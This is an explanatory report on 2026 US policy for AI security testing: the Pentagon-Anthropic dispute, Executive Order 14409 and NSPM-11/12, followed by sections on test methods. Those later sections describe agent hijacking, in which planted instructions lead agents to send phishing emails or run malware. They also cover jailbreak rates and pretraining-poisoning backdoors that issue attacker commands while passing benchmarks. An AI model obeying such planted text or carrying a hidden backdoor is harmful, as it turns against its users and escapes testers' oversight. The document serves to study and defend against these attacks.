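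Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 statute, but Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation and related enforcement by agencies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

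The Pentagon never completely stopped using Anthropic's models. It let the NSA keep Mythos for what officials called "experimental" use, and senior NSA officials argued that finding flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. In May, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In mid-July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month it told them they didn't have to do so yet. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

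### The Pentagon as a judge of its suppliers

This history made it harder to present the Pentagon as a neutral tester. Trump's order bound federal agencies but not states or cities. Under the plan Axios described, a city that wanted to use Claude might have had to wait for a test by the department that was calling Claude's maker, Anthropic, a national security risk. When a New York Times reporter asked Michael in May whether Anthropic could do anything to regain favour, he answered, "not at the Department of War".

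Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Such a supplier might reasonably fear that a dispute over contract terms would affect its test results, even if the testers were scrupulous. OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon was more flexible than that. The company says its military contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If that is right, it is harder to explain why similar limits made Anthropic a security risk.

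Several facts count in the Pentagon's favour. Neither court case depended on a security test of Claude, so the episode does not show that the department's testers would falsify one. The NSA kept using Mythos while the Pentagon, its parent department, was denouncing Anthropic, so the agency's technical staff could evidently judge a model on its merits despite the quarrel. Michael's stated objection in November was that Anthropic would not permit battlefield management or weapons development. That objection does not apply to civilian uses, such as in a city's parking office, so a Pentagon tester could have approved Claude for them without contradicting him.

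The feud could also have affected testing at Commerce. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and some officials thought it did so because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June, Commerce used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. Political appointees could put pressure on either agency, though the Pentagon's conflict of interest was more obvious because it buys AI for its own operations and was in a dispute with a supplier.

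### Whether ONCD could settle it

The White House had to choose between the agencies. Congress had created ONCD, a White House office, in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) doubted that ONCD could do that job. Cairncross had acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that he lacked a "technical background in cyber". The office had 85 staff and faced a $3 million budget cut.

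Frazier, a law scholar, put more weight on how Congress had designed the office. Congress gave the director many duties but few powers that the president did not already have, so a director's influence depends on the president's confidence. Frazier proposed that Congress give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy, as it has put the US trade representative in charge of trade policy.

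Events in May partly support this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly pushed for an executive order because he was concerned that Cairncross was moving too slowly, and neither of them had warning when Trump postponed it. The Wall Street Journal's later account is more favorable to Cairncross, describing him as an ally of Bessent and a winner when Trump signed an order in June. Some officials even resented Cairncross for having too much influence.

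Before Frazier's article appeared, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended Cairncross, saying that he was doing excellent work and that ONCD was in constant communication with the leading developers. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that she also cited praise from executives at OpenAI and Microsoft. Companies have good reason to be polite about an office that is writing rules for them, and Huston's statement did not address ONCD's lack of formal power. By then ONCD had itself proposed the new intelligence centre, so Commerce had little reason to expect it to weigh the alternatives impartially.

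### Making review a condition of federal contracts

According to Mitchell, some officials wanted an order requiring developers to submit models for review before release if they wanted federal contracts. The government routinely sets terms for its suppliers, so this would probably have been easier to defend legally than a general licensing rule. It might also have put more pressure on developers than the Pentagon plan. A developer that refused the review could have lost all its federal business, whereas one whose model failed the Pentagon's test might lose government customers only for that model.

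Companies that sold nothing to the federal government, including many developers of freely downloadable models, could have ignored the plan. While the ban on its products held, Anthropic would also have had little to lose by refusing to take part.

By 20 May the officials drafting the order had dropped the idea and provided only for voluntary vetting. They had also put off deciding what the government should do if it found a model dangerous.

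## What the June 2026 directives gave the Pentagon

President Trump was due to sign the resulting order on Thursday 21 May. The White House had invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch, but it called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump signed a slightly altered version on 2 June and two national security memoranda over the next ten days. These three documents gave the Pentagon several new jobs in AI security, but not the job of testing the models that ordinary civilian agencies, states and cities use.

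### The draft of 21 May

The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published in full, invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The NSA would lead classified tests of the models' hacking ability. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said agencies had previously needed "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the agencies now felt ready to study a model themselves.

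The best-documented objector was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March. He called Trump that morning without telling White House staff and warned that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. Pigman (2026) reports in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* that officials had thought Sacks supported the order until the night before, when he began to worry that a voluntary review could become compulsory. On his podcast that month, Sacks had called the concerns about Mythos legitimate but saw no need for government approvals because companies were already holding such models back.

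Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

Accounts conflict over who else intervened. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* named both men alongside Sacks. Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg's call. Other reports said Trump declined because several chief executives could not attend the signing and planned to send deputies.

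The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), but technology companies had also pushed to cut the access period from 90 days to 14. Ninety days is long relative to the pace of model releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month span in which companies released six models, and doubt that CAISI had the staff to review them all. An industry source asked Axios whether a developer could share its model with allied governments' testers during the 90 days.

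The law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worth issuing despite these drawbacks. They pointed out that most of the draft concerned the government's defence of its own computers. They also argued that if the order were dropped, the government would still get access to new models informally, on terms it set case by case.

The draft does not mention the Pentagon testing plan. The White House may not have abandoned it, though, because ONCD was hinting privately that it was working on AI security initiatives besides the order.

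### From 90 days to 30

Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Cairncross worked with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies helped by telling officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put the matter off for ever. Trump approved a new version on the night of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. He signed it the next day as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

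The draft and the signed order are almost identical. The only important change is from "90 days" to "30 days". The draft also listed the director of NIST among the officials to be consulted about frontier models, while the signed order lists the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* reported this second change, which meant Commerce would be consulted at cabinet level. Neither text mentions CAISI, which was already testing models. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, called its absence "hard to ignore" in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

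The ban on compulsory licensing was already in the May draft, word for word, though several reports presented it as part of the new, softer version. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks and an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, with pushing for it, but if they secured it, they did so before the cancelled ceremony.

The clause is also weaker than a ban. It begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" and lists compulsory licences, preclearance and permits for new AI models, so agencies cannot cite that section to justify a licensing scheme. An agency could still try to use a power under another law, such as the export controls that Commerce applied to Anthropic later that month. Sacks nevertheless assured critics that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing and would not become an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters'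 *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

Developers can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", not before public release, as the press often reported. Trusted partners are organizations that get a model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the developer chooses them together with the government. If a developer planned to give its model to a few banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's 30 days would fall in August. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms.

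### Who does what under the order

Much of the order covers defending government computers against attackers who use AI, and it follows existing legal boundaries. Trump gave the Secretary of War 30 days to prioritize defending the Pentagon's own systems. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, had the same deadline for its part.

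Trump ordered CISA to issue binding directives and other guidance for civilian federal systems. CISA also had to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools. These could include covered frontier models, the order's term for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order mentions state and local governments only here, as organizations that need help defending themselves, and does not require anyone to test the AI those governments buy.

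The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. Its staff would coordinate the search for flaws so that groups did not get in each other's way, confirm that reported flaws were real, and decide which patches should come first. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and ONCD. The choice of the Treasury had puzzled people when it appeared in the draft, since CISA and NIST usually do this kind of work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suspected that it reflected Bessent's personal influence over AI policy.

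The Pentagon gained most from the section on frontier models, through the NSA, which is part of the department. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. They also had to design the voluntary program through which developers would show their models to the government. The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, but none of them can veto the decision.

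The wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. Grammatically, the director's "determination" seems to be the threshold itself, but Defense One took it to include judging whether each model passes that threshold. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August the White House limited the category to closed-source models, which their developers do not release for anyone to download.

A Pentagon agency would therefore test the capabilities of commercial models, but the order does not require any government office to wait for the results before buying one. Being designated "covered" does not mean a model failed. Trump told CISA to help agencies and states get covered models where appropriate, because a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to defenders. The designation does not show whether strangers could trick an agency's chatbot into revealing personal records.

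### The memorandum of 5 June

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) came closer to describing the kind of test such an agency would need. It defines AI security as protecting "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems, from design through deployment", which means that a secure system doesn't leak secrets, resists tampering and keeps working. The definition covers everything from chips and data centres to training data and finished applications, so a tester who followed it would examine far more than the model.

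The memorandum applies only to what it calls the national security enterprise, which consists of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". That last phrase is loose. A farm agency with a single classified network might qualify, and it's unclear whether the memorandum would then govern the agency's ordinary computers too. But Trump did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Agriculture or Commerce, which suggests he didn't mean it to govern the everyday work of civilian departments.

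Two of its orders matter most for testing, and both set a deadline of 3 October, 120 days after the signing. First, the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security work. Second, those two officials and the NSA director had to write a joint strategy and guidance setting baseline AI security practices. Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury would help with the guidance. ONCD and the president's science adviser would review both documents before publication, and the testing methods could stay partly classified.

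The Pentagon thus became a joint author of the test methods, but not the tester for everyone who would use them. The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing across the national security enterprise but doesn't name the office that should carry it out. An intelligence agency could presumably test its own system with the standard methods. NSPM-11 also doesn't specify what should happen to a model that does badly. Axios's sources didn't say what would happen under the earlier plan either.

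Two other provisions could also help the testers. The NSA was to develop partnerships with willing companies through its AI Security Center, and these might include joint exercises in attacking AI systems. White House officials had 90 days to plan more computing capacity for national security work, including an AI test range, if Congress provided the money.

NSPM-11 requires the national security agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. Most readers took this as a response to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The rule would also help testers, because test results for one version of a model may not hold after its developer changes it.

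Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including the rule against switching systems off. A supplier could therefore lose a contract because of its behaviour even if its model passed every security test. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include a "test and evaluation" arrangement. The Pentagon could use such a waiver to keep testing models from a company it had otherwise dropped, much as the NSA had kept Mythos for experimental use.

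Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its guidance, including the framework that required tests of high-impact uses. Biden had made CAISI, under its earlier name, the government's main contact for AI companies. He had also told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, according to RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024). NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to write a new policy for AI in those systems.

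### A stronger committee and a weaker directive power

A week later, on 12 June, Trump signed NSPM-12, which sets policy for national security systems and keeps the NSA director as their National Manager. It barely mentions AI, but it determines who can give orders about the classified systems where agencies run AI models.

The White House re-established the Committee on National Security Systems with four members: the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the budget director and the NSA director. Each acts through a subordinate, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the meetings. The Pentagon has two of the four seats because the NSA is part of it. Commerce, CISA and ONCD can only recommend advisers. Every agency that owns a national security system must obey the committee's directives, so the committee could order all of them to test their AI models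 in a particular way.

The NSA director lost some independence. Trump told the committee to review the binding operational directives that the director had issued under Biden's rules, turn those worth keeping into its own directives, and have the NSA withdraw the originals. The director can still issue emergency directives when there is a substantial threat, but would now normally need the committee's support to require a routine AI test on every classified network.

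The budget director oversees how civilian agencies outside the intelligence community follow these rules, and the NSA can help by assessing the agencies' systems directly. Trump also told the committee to set up a working group to consider which civilian systems count as national security systems. A system's classification determines which security rules apply to an AI model running on it.

The table shows how the three directives, together with the existing law, divide the work.

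| Type of system | Who defends it | Who must test its AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon systems | The Secretary of War | The Pentagon, under the general testing rule in NSPM-11 |
| National security systems in other agencies | The head of the agency that runs the system, following the committee's directives | NSPM-11 requires testing but names no tester, so probably the agency itself |
| Ordinary civilian federal systems | The head of the agency, following CISA's directives | Nobody under the June directives, though separate budget-office rules on AI use apply |
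| State and local systems | The state or local government, with help from CISA if it wants it | Nobody under the June directives |

### One model, four buyers

Suppose a developer releases a new closed-source model and four government bodies want it. The Army would use it to plan vehicle repairs, the FBI to summarize classified case files, the Agriculture Department to answer farmers' questions about loans, and a state labour agency to help process unemployment claims.

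Under the plan Axios described in May, the Pentagon would have led security testing in all four cases before the offices started using the model.

Under the signed texts, the result is different for each of the four buyers. Before the model's release, the developer may have let the government see it, and the NSA may have measured its hacking ability. None of the buyers has to wait for that assessment, and they might not be able to read it, because the benchmarking process is classified and the order provides for sharing results only with AI developers and researchers.

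The Army is the simplest case because NSPM-11 covers the whole Pentagon, including its unclassified repair records. The Pentagon must have the model the Army uses tested, and it also helps write the testing methods.

The FBI's case files are classified, so the computer that holds them is a national security system. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* provision makes the head of the agency that operates such a system responsible for protecting it. NSPM-11 requires testing here too, so the FBI or its parent, the Justice Department, would probably arrange it using the methods that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence were told to write. The NSA could examine the system for weaknesses, but neither memorandum requires it to test the model.

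The Agriculture Department's loan chatbot is an ordinary civilian system, and the statute that CounselStack reproduces makes the secretary responsible for protecting it. The June directives do not require the Pentagon or anyone else to test the chatbot's model. That would change if the department put the same model on a classified network, for example to study threats to the food supply.

The June directives require nothing for the state labour agency. CISA might help it get a tool for finding flaws in its software, and the tool might run on the same model the agency uses. The agency would still have to find out for itself whether a claimant could trick the model into revealing someone else's file. It might have gained the most from the Pentagon plan, because it is less likely than the Army or the FBI to employ people who can run such a test.

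### Speed or caution

Critics of NSPM-11 thought that Trump had sacrificed safeguards for speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to adoption, and noted that the memorandum had dropped Biden's layers of review before deployment. The paper called this a bet that agencies could make AI safe while introducing it, instead of having to pass a check before each new step. It also found the memorandum's language on accountability strong but its means of enforcement weak.

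In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organization EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Biden's framework had banned some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and listed the minimum precautions agencies had to take. NSPM-11 has no equivalent list. EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although the law also protects many noncitizens.

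EPIC wrote four days after the signing, almost three months before the replacement policy was due. That policy could have restored some of the precautions. In the meantime, agencies had only a general instruction to test rigorously in place of a specific rule about testing before use.

The administration denied that there was a trade-off. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argued that Biden's memorandum had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. It said the new memorandum would quickly bring in advanced models from several companies while ensuring they were robust and controllable. Dependence on one supplier is a weakness, as the Pentagon had found when it tried to replace Claude. But using several suppliers means there are more models to test, and under NSPM-11 agencies must bring them in rapidly.

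Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the critics, citing the testing requirement and the NSA's new role as signs that the administration was becoming more careful. They disagree mostly because they compare the directives with different earlier policies. Klare compares them with Trump's 2025 policies, which stressed removing obstacles to AI companies, and by that standard they are cautious. EPIC and Small Wars Journal compare NSPM-11 with Biden's memorandum, which required more of agencies before they could use a system.

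In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gave separate, mixed assessments. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thought the government was sensibly building ways to trust technology that it could neither make itself nor do without. He contrasted Biden's reliance on NIST for testing frontier models with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. But he cautioned that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and he wanted Congress to write the main safeguards into law and pay for independent evaluation.

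Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admitted, especially in keeping human commanders responsible for how they use AI. But he questioned whether the administration would carry out its written policy, telling Axios that experienced people were leaving the government and that policy could change whenever the president's views did. That risk is particularly high for NSPM-11 because the officials who carry it out choose the tester and decide what to do about a bad result.

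## How the security of an AI model is tested

The White House required in NSPM-11 that the standard test methods cover "sustainment" (keeping a system secure after it enters service), but left the technical content to the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence. Published tests of AI security show what such methods need to specify and what even a careful tester will miss.

### What a test method has to specify

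CAISI has written in most detail about agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email and carry out several steps on its own. It usually receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents as one combined input, so a stranger who hides an instruction in a document may get the agent to obey it.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the unit tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The testers gave an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace and planted a malicious instruction in the data it would read. They counted a hijacking whenever the agent carried out that instruction. Some of the planted instructions were minor, such as sending a harmless email to a stranger. Others involved running a malicious program or sending a phishing email to everyone the user was meeting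 that day.

A test method has to define the system under test by more than the model's name. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers ran a compressed version because the developer seemed to serve that version to its own users. In the security tests, they left on the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic put around their public models but added none to the Chinese models, since an office running a downloaded model would get none. The scores therefore compare the products as people would use them, and don't show which model would be more secure without its filters.

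The method also has to describe the attacker. An applicant trying to trick a benefits office's chatbot can upload a letter but can't see the caseworker's conversation with it. A foreign intelligence service might know exactly which tools the chatbot has. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public hacking competition in which attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which harmful action they had to cause. This made their task easier than most real attacks, but they could not follow up after the agent replied, as a patient attacker might.

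Testers' own access varies too. Some can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Others have its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. With the weights, testers can run the model on their own machines, study its internal activity and see how it behaves without its safeguards. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights but reached the American models through cloud services. Pentagon testers would need the developer's permission to get a closed model's weights.

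The choice of attacks can greatly change the result. The strongest attack in the existing collection hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and British colleagues then designed attacks specifically for that model, using one set of tasks to develop them and another to measure them, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. None of 31 public attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI's automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other downloadable models but fewer than the closed American ones.

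Testers usually measure the share of attacks that succeed, but an average can hide the results that matter most. Across five harmful tasks, CAISI hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57% of the time. The rate was high for running a malicious program and low for the elaborate task of stealing the user's files, deleting them and sending a ransom note. An office with irreplaceable records would want to know both figures.

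Finally, the method needs rules for retesting after updates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an upgrade that resisted old attacks much better than the previous version. Results can also go out of date without an update, because attackers find new techniques.

### Comparing models, including DeepSeek's

The broadest evidence on hijacking comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the British and American testing institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contained hidden instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

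Participants hijacked every model at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. This supports having a central tester, who could collect attacks that work on the most resistant models and try them on the other models governments buy.

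CAISI had already used hijacking tests in a September 2025 comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its rules, DeepSeek's model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

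The jailbreak figures are easier to use than the hijacking ratio, which doesn't give the underlying rates. A rate twelve times as high could be 1.2% of attempts or 96%, depending on whether the baseline is 0.1% or 8%.

The following April, CAISI (2026) evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had implied a gap of about two months. CAISI reported on capability and cost but not on hijacking or jailbreaks, so an agency could not learn from this evaluation whether V4 was harder to trick than its predecessors.

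CAISI did include V4 as a comparison when it tested the security of GLM-5.2 that July. It published the results even though the White House had told it in June to stop publishing assessments. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other downloadable models. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assessed another Chinese model that month, again concentrated on hacking ability.

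### What a success rate means when attackers can try again

Suppose an attack on the benefits chatbot works 1% of the time, and that tries are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the odds of the next. Each try fails 99% of the time, so the chance that a hundred tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who tries a hundred times therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if an attack succeeds with probability p per try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

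If the true success rate of attacks is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a tester who sees no successes can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no successful attacks.

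But published results for repeated attacks show that real attempts are rarely independent. CAISI measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet over 25 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for that model, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. The figures for Opus 5 come from an Anthropic chart that Bruce Schneier discussed in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

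| Model | Success on one try | Success after repeated tries | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeated tries helped the attacker a good deal in every case, but less than the formula predicts, likely because the average success rate combines easy targets with hard ones. If attacks always succeeded in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the success rate would be 50% whether the attacker tried once or a thousand times.

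The assumption also fails in the other direction when attackers adapt. Somebody who reads each refusal and rewrites the attack has better odds on the next try than on the last, so a rate measured with fixed attacks can be far too low. CAISI raised its success rate from 11% to 81% by redesigning its attacks, whereas its 25 tries repeated the same ones. The formula is a useful warning about small percentages, but measuring how a model holds up against determined attackers requires having such people attack it.

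### Poisoned training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker may plant documents there that teach a model a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained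 on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made bigger models much harder to poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the backdoor produced nonsense instead of stealing data, and that the models were much smaller than frontier ones. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could make a government chatbot steal data. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

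A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text so that the finished agents would run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived the usual later training with clean data. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

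This took far more than 250 documents, because a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 in the experiment. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests.

It is also unclear whether larger models are always easier to poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used planted public discussions to shift which of two rival names a model preferred. Later training to follow instructions removed more of the effect from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest less than 15%. But the effect was a general preference, which later training may correct more easily than a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

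The most troubling result for a government tester is that Hu and colleagues' poisoned models seemed normal. The largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. A tester who knows the trigger can confirm a backdoor, but finding an unknown trigger by trying inputs is mostly luck. Knowing where the training text came from would help, but only the developer can supply that information. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

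### Leaked data, altered weights and unsafe files

A model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data. Testers check for this by adding distinctive fake records to the training data and then trying to get the model to reproduce them. If it does, it could probably reveal real records too, though a cleverer question might still extract records from a model that passes the test. This matters most to an agency that trains a commercial model further on its own case files, because a central tester who examined the model before that training could not have checked whether it would reveal them.

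Testers can't tell whether a model's weights have been stolen by questioning the model, because the original behaves the same after a theft. They have to examine the developer's computers, staff and cloud suppliers. A theft would matter to the model's government users because the thief could use the copy to look for ways to attack the original without the developer seeing. CAISI warns that anybody who runs a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

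Altered weights are easier to catch if the agency holds the files. Its staff can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone modifies even one number, and compare it with the developer's. A match shows that the agency has the copy the developer meant to send, though that copy could still contain a backdoor. An office that uses a model over a network doesn't have the weights, so it has to trust the provider or keep asking the same test questions and watch for changes in the answers, which might not reveal a subtle alteration.

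Downloaded models carry one more risk, because some file formats can contain program code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file. Malicious code could do damage before a tester asks the model a question. Security staff can scan the file on an isolated machine, though a scanner may miss unfamiliar code, or they can accept only formats that store just numbers and labels. These formats keep out malicious programs but don't remove a backdoor that the model learned in training.

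### What a capability test measures instead

In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken five hours to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network used as a capability test. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

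Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test set in an imaginary company that did sensitive research and kept its corporate, management and research systems in separate zones. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research zone. AISI gave them this goal and no further help.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable, but they don't prove that it will always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would have a 5% chance of the same result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with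 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI listed many reservations about the test. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main Windows protections, and no security team was responding to the attack. The network had none of the cloud services that most organizations use. An error in the router's settings also gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI thought the models could probably do more than the test had shown. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

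A benefits office could not learn from any of this whether an applicant's letter could hijack a chatbot running on GPT-6.2 Astra. In the AISI test, the model's task was to break in, and nobody tried to trick it into doing something else.

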